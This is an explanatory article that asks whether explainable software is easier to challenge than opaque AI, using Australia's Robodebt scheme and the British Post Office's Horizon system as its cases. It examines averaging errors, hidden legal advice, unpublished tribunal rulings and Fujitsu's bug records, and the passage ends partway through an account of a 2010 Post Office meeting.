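# Was simple, explainable software easier to challenge than opaque AI? Robodebt, Horizon and the case for interpretability

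## What makes an automated decision explainable, and what makes it open to challenge?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to determine it in practice, whether by fixed rules or by a model that has learned from data. Welfare agencies use it to calculate debts, lenders use it to score borrowers, and some criminal courts use it to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. To challenge a wrong decision is to seek to have it reviewed and reversed. Two scandals over conventionally programmed software, Robodebt and Horizon, cast doubt on the common assumption that this is easier when the software is simple enough to explain. On that assumption, an opaque system, whose reasons the people who need them cannot follow, is a new and worse problem.

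Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. It relied on income averaging, dividing a person's yearly income evenly over fortnights and treating the result as what they had earned in each. Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney, reports that the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people (Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

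Horizon is an accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu, that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in about September 1999. It sometimes showed losses that had never happened, and the Post Office used its figures to prosecute people who ran branches. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted as a result and many thousands were wrongly blamed for illusory losses.

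Robodebt and Horizon belong here because in practice the software's figure determined the outcome, though neither is a textbook example of a machine making decisions. Carney thinks it a stretch to call Robodebt automated decision-making, since it took an existing comparison of tax and welfare data and removed the staff who used to investigate the mismatches. Horizon only kept accounts, and people at the Post Office chose whom to prosecute.

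Robodebt and Horizon lasted for years, although Robodebt's averaging error can be explained in a sentence and Fujitsu's support staff described Horizon's faults in an internal known error log. Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Postmasters began complaining about Horizon almost as soon as it arrived, but it took group litigation by about 555 claimants to get a court to accept their case. According to *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023), the algorithm was "comparatively simple", so its harms were predictable from the outset, yet for many people the debts were "effectively uncontestable".

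### Four properties that "explainable" runs together

Part of the puzzle comes from treating "explainable" as a single property. The word can mean that the method is simple, that somebody can explain it, that the affected person has received the explanation, or that the output can be checked against an independent record.

Simplicity describes only the method, and Robodebt's method was simple. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, which called it a system of "extremely rigid" business rules that would stay in place until a human changed them. A simple rule can still be clearly wrong, and its simplicity does not stop an agency from applying it half a million times. Horizon was not simple in this sense. It ran the accounts of every branch in the country, and its bugs appeared only intermittently.

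There were people who could explain some of Horizon's errors. The Inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the system went live that it could produce false losses and gains. But a postmaster facing a shortfall could not ring those employees and ask, so it mattered a great deal who they worked for. Interpretability research tries to make the inner workings of neural networks easier to understand. This would allow more people to explain an output, but they might still not pass the explanation on to a claimant.

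Transparency means disclosing that a system is in use and how it works, including its rules, data and known faults. An explanation tells one person why the system gave a particular output. An agency could publish all its code and still leave a pensioner with no idea why she owes money. *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, points out that the Robodebt letters did not explain the basis for the debts.

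A person can use an independent record, such as a payslip or a published judgment, to challenge a decision without understanding the software. A casual worker with a payslip showing no earnings in a fortnight can refute a debt that assumes some, whether the debt came from averaging or a neural network. Someone who understands averaging perfectly but threw out their payslips is worse placed, because they know the figure may be wrong but cannot say what the right one is. Murray and colleagues give this as the reason so many of the debts could not be contested. The difficulty grew with time, since the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year.

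How much a missing payslip matters depends on who bears the burden of proof. Robodebt in effect required recipients to disprove the debt. Carney argues that the debts were unlawful partly because of this reversal, and partly because an average gave the department no real evidence of what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight. If the agency must prove the debt, an explanation of its method can be enough to win a challenge, because it exposes the gap in the agency's evidence, but a recipient who must disprove the debt gains very little from that explanation without pay records.

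### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks* identifies three sources of opacity in software such as spam filters, credit scoring and fraud detection. The first is deliberate secrecy, when a company or a state keeps the workings to itself. The second is technical illiteracy. Most people cannot read code, so giving it to them achieves little. The third comes from the nature and scale of machine learning. A training process adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit its data, so nobody writes out the model's rules, and even an expert who has all of those numbers may be unable to say why one applicant was unsuccessful.

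Neither Robodebt nor Horizon had the opacity of learned models, which is the only kind specific to machine learning. They had plenty of the other two kinds, secrecy and lack of expertise. Carney, drawing on the Royal Commission, says the details of Robodebt's method remained opaque because the government kept its workings secret. The expertise missing in Robodebt was as much legal as technical. Parliamentary committees looked at the scheme, but Carney says they had neither the expert submissions nor the staff to find the legal flaw that eventually ended it. Few postmasters could have audited Horizon, a national accounting system, even with the source code.

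People use the phrase "black box" for all of these situations. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, Australia's federal ombudsman recently applied it to a tool that sets home-care funding for older people, because the public had no meaningful explanation of how the tool turned an assessor's entries into a result. That complaint is about disclosure, and it could apply to a program ten lines long.

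Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and plain language or an expert on the claimant's side addresses technical illiteracy. Interpretability research addresses the complexity of learned models, so it would not have helped someone who received a Robodebt letter in 2016. The system was opaque to that person even though its arithmetic was simple.

### The steps of a challenge

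A challenge that fully succeeds goes through five steps:

1. The person learns that software made the decision.
2. They learn why it came out as it did.
3. They get evidence that it is wrong.
4. They reach a body with the power to reverse it.
5. The reversal leads to system-wide correction, in which the institution withdraws or repairs the system and redoes its past outputs.

This list is for comparing cases and has no legal standing. It resembles the questions Carney asks about an imaginary successor to Robodebt: how people would discover the automation, how they could get a decision reviewed, whether individual reviews would lead to systemic action, and whether the government would fix a flaw once someone exposed it. Real cases skip steps (the worker with the payslip never needs to learn why), but the list shows where a challenge can stall.

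A challenge can stall at the very beginning if people do not know that a decision was automated. Carney dates public awareness of Robodebt's automation to between February 2017, when some successful tribunal applicants knew of it, and March 2018, by which time any interested Australian did. Disclosure has remained limited. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees freedom of information, checked 23 agencies' websites for *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. It found that 17% disclosed automated decision-making in the information that the Act requires them to publish, and another 9% were probably using it without saying so there. For the remaining 74%, the reviewers could not tell from the published information or outside sources whether agencies used it. Some of those agencies may not automate decisions, so the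 74% does not show how many conceal it.

Reaching a body that can reverse an automated decision is harder than finding somebody to complain to. Robodebt's critics ran a social media campaign, #NotMyDebt, but ministers deflected it. According to Carney, the ombudsman failed to scrutinise whether the scheme was legal. A tribunal could provide external review by looking at the facts afresh and remaking an individual decision, but Carney argues that the government gamed this route to avoid accountability. In Britain the criminal courts could reject a Horizon figure but seldom did. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that only 50 to 60 of the approximately 1,000 people prosecuted escaped conviction.

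An example with invented numbers shows how much a better explanation might help. Suppose each of the first four steps succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others. Then about 24% of people with a wrong output get it reversed (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the explanation were perfect, so that everyone who knows about the software also learned why it decided as it did, the share would rise to 34%. The true gain could be larger, because a person who understands averaging knows which payslips to look for. If that raised the chance of getting evidence from 70% to 90%, the share would be 44%, and more than half of the wrong outputs would still stand.

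Even if only one in a thousand of the 526,000 people affected by Robodebt had won a challenge, there would have been more than 500 favourable rulings, so somebody was nearly bound to win. Correcting the whole system then depends on how the institution responds to its first defeats. People were winning Robodebt cases at the tribunal by February 2017, but the scheme ran for more than two and a half years after that. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal cases to the attention of senior officials, and the publication of important first-instance rulings on social security. Both proposals are meant to help one person's win lead to correction for everyone else.

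Correcting past outputs takes even longer. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for Robodebt's victims on 23 June 2026, more than six years after the government abandoned the scheme's central method. More than five years after postmasters won their group litigation, the Inquiry was still recommending how to compensate people properly.

### Two claims to test

Robodebt and Horizon alone cannot settle whether simple software was easier to challenge than opaque AI. A comparison also needs cases in which nobody could say why the system decided as it did, and it must allow for other differences between cases, such as legal aid, the politics of the programme and the sums at stake. Carney imagines two other schemes, one with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, and one with similar political appeal that uses a sophisticated learned model. He doubts that either would have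 ended without a change of government under the review system of the time. If he is right, Robodebt's simplicity counted for little, and the scheme fell on a point of law. A thought experiment is weak evidence, but it suggests checking whether real challenges succeeded because the software was simple or because the scheme was unlawful.

The other claim is a hope that making AI understandable will let institutions overturn its errors. In policy, this often becomes the view that citizens should have enough information about a decision "to challenge that decision and seek redress", as the University of Technology Sydney commentary puts it. The Royal Commission asked for more than information. Its recommendation on automated decisions calls for plain-language accounts of the process, independent expert access to the rules and algorithms, and a clear path to review. A companion recommendation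 proposes a body to monitor and audit the systems. The Commission did not expect explanation alone to carry a case through all five steps.

Interpretability could help find errors that nobody had noticed even if explainable software was no easier to challenge than opaque AI. Courts might have quickly thrown out systems that nobody could explain, because no official could defend them. But the hope of finding errors this way assumes that the institution wants to know about them. Williams was satisfied that a number of senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that Horizon could produce false figures, yet for practical purposes the Post Office went on treating its data as always accurate.

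## Why did Robodebt last for years when its flaw fitted in a sentence?

Robodebt's designers assumed that a person's yearly pay shows what they earned in any given fortnight. Anyone who has worked irregular shifts knows it doesn't. Officials had the objection in writing before the scheme began, and tribunal members repeated it to them hundreds of times afterwards.

### The averaging error in numbers

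Australia pays welfare benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Employers report wages to the tax office as an annual total. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) describes how, under Robodebt, the department divided this total by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had declared each fortnight.

Suppose a casual worker earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights without claiming benefits, then has no shifts for the next 13 and claims unemployment benefit. She correctly declares no income while on benefit. Her employer keeps her on its books throughout and reports $13,000 for the full year. Averaging turns that into $500 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

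Suppose that the benefit's income test ignores the first $104 of earnings a fortnight, cuts the payment by 50 cents for each dollar from there to $254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. On an assumed income of $500, the cut works out as follows:

- $150 × 0.50 = $75.00
- $246 × 0.60 = $147.60
- total for the fortnight: $222.60

Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe $2,893.80, although she owes nothing. The department would also add a 10% "recovery fee", bringing the bill to $3,183.18. The rates are illustrative, and others would change the size of the debt, but any test that reduces the benefit of someone earning $500 would give her a false one.

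Suppose instead that a man earns $500 in every fortnight of the year, claims benefit for 13 of them and declares nothing. He really has been overpaid $2,893.80. His employer also reports $13,000 for the year, so the tax record doesn't show which of the two owes money. Before Robodebt, compliance officers looked into such mismatches, often by asking the employer for details.

The dates employers reported also mattered. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a page published by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, the department often spread wages over whatever period of employment the employer had given. If the casual worker's employer had listed only her 13 working fortnights, the average would have been the correct $1,000 and there would have been no debt. The method failed when the employer's dates covered gaps in the work or uneven pay. Students were especially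 exposed because, as Whiteford later wrote for Austaxpolicy, the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Uneven pay was normal among the people the scheme targeted. Whiteford cites official statistics for 2018 showing that pay varied from one period to the next for about a quarter of all employees and 51% of casual workers. His later research for the Royal Commission found that almost no welfare recipients with income had completely stable earnings while the scheme was running, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Carney notes that the departments already held data contradicting the assumption of steady pay.

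### Bad arithmetic and bad law

The arithmetic made individual debts wrong, and separate legal faults made them invalid. The Social Security Act lets officials use a form of averaging in certain defined circumstances. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), a digest of the Royal Commission's findings, explains that officials seldom averaged incomes before Robodebt. When they did, the recipient had usually agreed, and other information suggested that the result would be reliable.

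Robodebt dropped those conditions. The department raised debts on the average alone, although the law ties entitlement to income in each fortnight, and it reversed the burden of proof, which the law places on the government. The penalty had even less basis, because the department could lawfully charge one only with strong evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income, and an average provides none.

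A debt can be lawful but inaccurate. In 2015 the government could have asked Parliament to authorise averaging, as its own lawyers said it would have to. Had Parliament agreed, the casual worker's $2,893.80 would still have been a false measure of what she had received, but she would have lost the legal argument that eventually ended the scheme. Carney's British example of what can happen next is Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. It counts income when people receive it rather than when they earn it, and the payments of people with intermittent earnings swung dramatically. The British government refused to change the scheme despite adverse findings, arguing successfully that it would cost too much to rebuild.

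### Who knew, and when

Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments agency Centrelink, devised and operated the scheme. The Department of Social Services looked after welfare policy and the law behind it.

Government departments had written evidence of Robodebt's legal and arithmetical flaws before the scheme began. In June 2014, officials at Human Services proposed using averaged tax data to determine people's entitlements. They wrote that "legislation itself is not a barrier" and cited the section of the Act that allows limited averaging. The Royal Commission called this a complete misunderstanding of the section. In December 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt produced by "annual smoothing" might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services also compared averaged debts with debts its staff had calculated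 manually, and the two differed in just over 95% of cases. The comparison does not show how large the differences were, but the Commission read it as proof that averaging overwhelmingly gave inaccurate results.

In January 2015 Social Services again objected that the plan would need new legislation. Human Services responded by removing the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from the draft brief for the minister. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed a brief on 20 February that still said the plan required a change in the law. The version that went to Cabinet's budget committee in March hid the method by leaving out any explicit mention of averaging, and promised "no change to how income is assessed".

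A trial in May and June 2015 gave officials another warning. Human Services contacted 2,600 people, and about 60% did not respond. Since the department would average the income of anyone who did not respond, the Royal Commission concluded that about 60% of the planned interventions would probably lead to inaccurate debts. Officials drafted a brief on the trial for the department's secretary, its most senior public servant, but a general manager stopped the brief. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told her superiors that the process did not collect the information needed to investigate a mismatch properly. The online version went live that July.

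From late 2016, people outside the department were criticising the scheme too. The department was sending 20,000 letters a week, according to a Senate committee figure cited by Whiteford, and recipients began posting their stories online. In January 2017 the head of the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare advocacy body, was pressing the minister on averaging and the reversed burden of proof. That month the acting secretary of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The department had never obtained any advice, internal or external, on averaging as the scheme used it. The Royal Commission found that the secretary, Kathryn Campbell, had the request stopped because she was concerned the Ombudsman might discover the scheme was unlawful.

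Part of the public argument was about the wrong number. About 80% of the first letters the department sent between July and December 2016 ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. The department denied this, but the larger error was among the 80%. Whiteford reports that nearly 70% of Robodebt's debts involved full or partial averaging. If that proportion held in the first six months, about 56 of every 100 letters led to an averaged debt, and going by the department's own 2014 comparison, nearly all of those debts were inaccurate.

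Changes made by the minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, in early 2017 required staff to complete a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. The department also suspended averaging in some unfinished reviews until August. Tudge kept the averaging method and left the burden of proof unchanged. The government also used information about critics' welfare records to answer them in the media, which the Commission called an abuse of the minister's power.

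The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in early 2017 and reported in April. He could have identified the legal flaw, but the two departments deceived his office. They withheld the 2014 legal advice, and Social Services falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet its concerns. The Ombudsman raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, and officials dismissed the question.

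By then the legal argument against Robodebt was public. Peter Hanks, a senior barrister, had set it out in a speech in July 2017, and Carney published a journal article on it in 2018. According to The Canberra Times, the article and a further tribunal ruling prompted Social Services to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In August 2018 the firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permitted. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

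Outsiders could see the arithmetic by the beginning of 2017 and the legal argument a few months later, but they did not know that the government's own lawyers agreed with them. That emerged only when the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme could compel evidence. The commission says the Commonwealth gave it more than 958,000 documents.

This record makes it unlikely that the scheme survived because people failed to understand it. The Commission wrote of one minister that it "did not take a genius to see" how averaging would go wrong. The Commission gave more weight to money as an explanation. The 2015 budget had counted on A$1.7 billion in savings over five years, which the government could not achieve without averaging. Officials who understood the flaw also knew that admitting it would cost the government those savings. Several of them avoided being formally told about it by leaving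 advice in draft, cancelling a request for advice or stopping a brief.

### What the letters told people

The department's first letter pointed out a difference between the recipient's declarations and the tax office's data, gave an income figure and a period of employment, and directed the person to a website to explain the difference. It did not ask for payment. The letters did not explain the basis for the debts.

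The omission mattered because a truthful reply could create a false debt. The department averaged the income of people who did not respond, people who could not account for the difference, and people who agreed with the tax data. The casual worker in the example did earn $13,000 from that employer. If she confirmed the amount and dates without giving a fortnightly breakdown, the department would treat her as having earned $500 a fortnight while she was on benefit. A sentence in the letter explaining how the department would use the figure could have prompted her to look for payslips showing when she was paid. For someone who still had them, that might well have prevented the debt.

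Many people would not have benefited, because they had no payslips or never saw the letter. Whiteford reports that 52% of the reviews that ended in a debt between 2016 and 2019 concerned people who no longer received payments, so the department often had an old address for them. Others could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Many simply paid, partly because they could not get their old wage records.

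The department improved its letters. Whiteford's chronology lists clearer language and better explanations among the changes of February 2017, when the scheme was also renamed. The scheme ran for another 33 months. There are no figures on whether more people contested their debts after the change, so the new letters may have helped some people, but they did not lead to system-wide correction.

### The rulings that nobody published

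Recipients who disputed a debt had to ask the department to review its own decision before they could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Nobody knows how many asked for this review, because the department did not label Robodebt cases as such. Carney recounts that even to count the tribunal cases, the Royal Commission had to have debt files inspected by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings.

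Very few cases resulted, roughly 545 in total. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who became the first president of the tribunal's replacement, gives 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging. The tribunal accepted averaging in about 114 others. Bill Shorten, the minister who answered for the scheme in Parliament after a change of government, gave a slightly lower figure of 424 for the department's losses in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

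Carney estimates that one debt in 2,000 reached external review. Dividing the 794,000 debts by the 431 losses alone gives a similar figure, and including the 114 other cases makes it about one in 1,450. On either count, more than 99.9% of the debts were never reviewed by anyone independent of the department. The tribunal rejected or doubted averaging in 79% of the cases it heard. The people who brought those cases were probably not typical, because someone who pursues a dispute that far is more likely to have a strong case and the energy to argue it.

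Carney made one of the earliest of these rulings on 8 March 2017, in the tribunal's first tier. He had asked the department specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. He set the debt aside because averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He made four more such rulings that year, and in September he learned that the government would not renew his appointment after almost 40 years. The Royal Commission found too little evidence to infer that the decision was an attempt to prevent scrutiny.

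A government department that loses a case like this should normally either appeal or accept the ruling and change what it does. Human Services did neither. Its lawyers concluded that Carney's decision contained no error they could challenge, but the department kept averaging on the basis that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. In later cases, it did not tell the tribunal about his ruling, although its duties as a government litigant required it to. The 114 decisions in the department's favour gave it little support. The Canberra Times reports that, according to the Royal Commission, those decisions did not consider the legal provisions that bore on whether averaging was lawful.

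The tribunal's rules made this possible. First-tier hearings took place in private, usually with only the recipient present, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions (the law now requires it to publish significant ones). An appeal would have gone to the second tier, which usually published its decisions. Kyrou quotes a May 2018 recommendation not to appeal because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

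Some of the inaction was less calculated. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran Human Services' internal reviews, told the Royal Commission that she had never read the key 2017 ruling, and that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*). The department's secretary was not told of the adverse rulings either. But overwork does not explain why the department never appealed. Carney testified that during his long tenure it "rapidly appealed" when a major policy was at stake (The New Daily, *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt*, 2023).

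Losing quietly was financially attractive. The government eventually repaid or wrote off A$1.751 billion, or about A$2,200 for each of the 794,000 debts. At that average, giving up the 431 debts it lost on would have cost around A$950,000, while applying the tribunal's reasoning to everyone would have cost the whole A$1.751 billion. As long as each ruling affected one person, the department could lose nearly four cases in five and still keep more than 99.9% of the money.

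When a Federal Court judge approved the class action settlement in 2021, he said that much of the hardship "could have been avoided" if the Commonwealth had heeded the tribunal's decisions or appealed them to a court. The passage appears in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*.

### Amato and what followed

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought the cases that ended the scheme. It had seen a sharp rise in calls about Robodebt from 2016. In February 2019 it asked the Federal Court to review a debt of more than $3,700 that Centrelink had raised against a former student, Madeleine Masterton. Within a week Centrelink reduced the debt to about $600. At the first case management hearing it accepted the income she had originally declared, which left no debt. The Commonwealth then argued that the court had nothing left to decide, and the case produced no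 ruling on averaging.

The next case nearly ended the same way. Deanna Amato, another former student, learned of a debt of just over $3,200, plus a 10% penalty, when the government took her tax refund of about $1,700 as a repayment. Once she sued, Centrelink asked her employers for her pay details and cut the debt to $1.48. In September 2019 the department dropped even that, but it refused to pay interest on the money it had taken. Whiteford explains that the case continued because of this refusal. The government conceded a week before trial, and on 27 November 2019 the Federal Court declared the debt unlawful. The conclusion that Amato owed money was irrational in the legal sense, because there was no evidence capable of supporting it. The penalty and the seizure of her refund were therefore unlawful too.

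The ruling had consequences for everyone else because an internal government memo of 19 November had already ended the practice of raising debts on averaged income alone. A class action followed, which the parties settled in November 2020. The government agreed to refund about A$721 million, cancel A$398 million in debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, or roughly A$280 for each of some 400,000 eligible people before legal costs. Some of them thought this inadequate and appealed. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million to settle the appeal, more than four times the original compensation.

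The numbers that appear in news reports are often lower than the Royal Commission's, because they count something different.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 794,000 debts, 526,000 people | All debts without legal foundation, and everyone who faced one | Carney, from the Royal Commission |
| 381,000 people, A$746 million | People who had paid and received refunds | Self Employed Australia, quoting the Royal Commission |
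| 373,000 people, A$721 million | Expected refunds when the parties settled in November 2020 | Whiteford |

The statement that the scheme "wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people" covers only those who had paid something. About 145,000 more people had debts that the government cancelled without making a refund. The government reduced to zero every debt that involved averaging, including any owed by people who really had been overpaid, so the total of 794,000 counts debts that had no legal basis, not people who owed nothing.

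Consequences for the officials came later and were modest. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former public servants had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services while the 2015 Cabinet submission was being prepared, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared Morrison, Campbell and two other officials of corruption. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions made to its investigators were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

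The government then released the chapter of the Royal Commission's report that had been sealed since 2023. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the chapter recommended investigations by the federal police, the anti-corruption commission, a legal professional body and the heads of departments, and that all of these investigations had finished by then. Both findings of corruption concern officials who misled people with the power to stop the scheme. Morrison's case is less clear-cut, because the Royal Commission had found that he failed to make an obvious inquiry and so allowed Cabinet to be misled, while the anti-corruption commission blamed his failure to notice the misleading advice on shortcomings in the departments.

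### Did simplicity help once a judge was looking?

Robodebt's simplicity arguably made it easier to defeat once it reached a court. Less than ten months passed between the Masterton filing and the Amato judgment, and the government gave in both times without defending its method at trial. Carney called the legal question "kindergarten law", and there was nothing technical to argue about. Had the debts come from a complicated statistical model, the Commonwealth could have called experts to testify that it was accurate on average, and legal aid lawyers would have needed their own experts. A judge might have taken years to decide whether the model's output counted as evidence.

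This is probably right about the last few months. The government had no respectable defence, and it could not hide that because anyone could follow the method. But because it conceded, no judge ever heard a contested argument about averaging, so Amato's case cannot show how much the method's simplicity would have helped at a trial.

The tribunal offers a better test because its members decided disputed cases, and they accepted the same simple method in about 114 of 545. A member could follow the calculation without knowing whether the law allowed it. Masterton and Amato did not get their debts reduced by explaining averaging either. Centrelink recalculated Amato's using independent pay records from her employers. The legal ground would also apply to more complex software. An agency that must prove a debt and has no evidence of it should lose whether its figure comes from division by 26 or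 from a model with a billion parameters, although with the model it may take longer to establish that there is no evidence.

The flaw's simplicity also cannot explain why it took so long to reach a judge. The Commonwealth avoided a ruling on Masterton's debt by wiping it out, and Amato's case continued only because of a dispute over interest. If the department had paid her the interest, it could have argued again that there was nothing to decide, and averaging might have continued until another claimant with a lawyer brought a case.

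Carney points to an older case that involved no software, in which the High Court ruled in 1977 on the government's practice of refusing unemployment payments to school leavers over the summer holiday. Hanks notes that the case took only months, when most of Australia's modern system for reviewing government decisions did not yet exist. Robodebt's recipients had a free tribunal, an ombudsman and legal aid, but they waited more than four years.

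## Who knew about Horizon's faults, and why did courts believe it?

Horizon is a weaker example of simple software than Robodebt, because nobody could have explained it in a sentence. Besides keeping the accounts, it ran the tills in thousands of branches, handled payments for banks, energy companies and government departments, and processed about six million transactions a day. Mr Justice Fraser, the High Court judge who heard the postmasters' group claim, wrote in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) that the sums were mostly plain addition. The hard part was making sure that each item entered the accounts exactly once. Terminals sometimes failed to pass messages to each other, and Fujitsu released four or five changes to the software every working day.

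Fujitsu's engineers could explain each separate fault once they had investigated it, which in some cases took more than a year. They put their explanations in internal records that the postmasters (formally subpostmasters, self-employed people who ran branches under contract) could not see.

### One transfer recorded four times

In October 2015 Fujitsu opened a file on a problem at Dalmellington, in Scotland. The postmaster there ran a main branch and an "outreach" branch, the name for a part-time service in a van or village hall. She had sent £8,000 in a sealed pouch from one to the other. Fujitsu's *The BED Report (29 BED as Identified by Fraser J)* (2021), which the company wrote for the Post Office after the trial, and Fraser's appendix together give the sequence:

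1. The postmaster logged in to declare her cash. The terminal then timed out and logged her off.
2. The forced log-out failed to close a small program that runs after each log-on, which stayed on the system's list of unfinished tasks.
3. She logged back in and recorded the delivery of the pouch. Horizon checked the list, found that it was not empty, and treated the delivery as incomplete. It left the delivery screen open with the Enter key working.
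4. She pressed Enter three more times, and each time Horizon recorded the £8,000 again.

Horizon now showed £32,000 arriving at the outreach branch. The pouch held £8,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short, and the Post Office expected postmasters to cover shortfalls. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, called the postmaster lucky, because she controlled both ends of the transfer and knew how much had left the main branch. A few weeks later, the Post Office cancelled the £24,000 shortfall with a "transaction correction", an adjustment its staff sent to a branch's accounts.

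Fujitsu then searched for other pouches that Horizon had recorded more than once and found 112 cases at 88 branches since February 2010, 65 of them in the first year. It had released fixes in April 2010 and January 2011, but duplicates kept appearing until a third fix in January 2016. Only one call about the problem had reached its specialist support team. Fujitsu linked only 47 of the 112 cases to the fault found at Dalmellington. The Post Office or the branches had corrected nearly all 112, and Fraser found no evidence that anyone ended up paying for this fault.

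Even so, it went unidentified for more than five years. Each case looked exactly like a postmaster recording the same pouch twice by mistake. The Post Office's barrister made that point at trial, apparently thinking it helped his client, but Fraser thought it helped the postmasters, because a fault with no visible sign is easy to blame on the user. A postmaster could see only one case, while anyone comparing 112 similar ones would suspect the software.

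### The 29 bugs, errors and defects

Before the trial, the two sides' computer experts drew up a table of 29 suspected faults. The judge ruled on every entry, and *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists the results. Five of the better-documented ones show how varied the faults were. The counts of branches and instances are Fujitsu's.

| Fault | Years | What went wrong | Known extent |
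|---|---|---|---|
| Callendar Square | 2000–2010 | One terminal did not pass on a transfer, so a user could enter it again on another | "a number of sites most weeks", in an engineer's words |
| Cash sent out | 2007 | When staff entered two identical bags separately, Horizon deducted only one | 50 branches |
| Cash received | 2010 | A branch could record the same pouch twice | 65 instances |
| Receipts and payments mismatch | 2010 | Pressing "Cancel" at one screen cleared a discrepancy in the branch but left it in the Post Office's accounts | 62 branches |
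| Suspense account | 2010–2013 | Entries from 2010 came back in 2011 and again in 2012 | 14 branches |

Five of the 29 entries had no effect on branch accounts, and one of those came from communication failures outside Horizon. Some of the others covered several faults, so the judge counted about 30 faults that could have affected a branch's accounts. He found that the first version of Horizon, which ran until 2010, was "not remotely robust" and that the second was of questionable robustness. The third, from 2017, was far better.

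The judge ruled on what Horizon could do and made no finding on whether a bug had caused any particular claimant's losses. He left that to later trials, which never took place because the parties settled.

### Who could see what

| Who | What they could see | What they lacked or left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu's specialist support staff | Fault reports from all branches, the known error log and the live accounts | Often recorded faults they could not explain as user error |
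| Post Office managers | Fujitsu's reports on some faults, with the branches affected | Did not tell the branches, or use their contractual right to see the log |
| Post Office prosecutors | Extracts of branch data, Fujitsu's witness statements and some reports of faults | Did not give the defence all they had |
| Judges and juries | Whatever the two sides put in evidence | Had no known error log before the group claim |
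| Postmasters | Their own receipts and a limited set of reports | Could not see other branches' problems or Fujitsu's changes to their accounts |

Problems that the ordinary help desks could not solve went to Fujitsu's Software Support Centre, a team of about 30 people in a secure area. It took 27,005 calls between 2001 and 2004, or roughly 563 a month. Its staff opened a ticket, called a PEAK, for each problem. If the problem was new, someone described the symptoms and what to do about them in the known error log, which was the nearest thing Horizon had to a collection of explanations. Later tickets referred to that entry, so support staff could search for similar complaints and find out whether other branches had made them.

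Some of the explanations Fujitsu recorded were wrong. In November 2013 a branch reported that its cash declarations were sometimes thousands of pounds short. The Post Office's auditors visited and ruled out user error. Anne Chambers, an engineer at the support centre, wrote that she could not tell why the figures did not match, then closed the ticket as a user's mistake, with no fault in the product. Earlier, a visiting engineer had seen sales appear on a screen without anyone entering them, and Fujitsu closed that ticket the same way. Fraser concluded that staff had used "user error" as a default when they could not find a cause. Fujitsu had far more information than anyone else, but its engineers did not always understand the system, and their records made postmasters look more careless than they were.

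Post Office managers knew about some of the faults too. At least one member of its finance team attended a meeting in 2010 about the receipts and payments mismatch. The note of the meeting listed the risks if the fault became widely known. Branches would have "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies", and the news might affect "ongoing legal cases". Those present considered three remedies:

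- Fujitsu could write the missing figure into each branch's accounts, which might raise questions about tampering.
- The Post Office could recover or refund the money through its own ledgers, although the branches' accounts showed no discrepancy.
- It could write off about £20,000.

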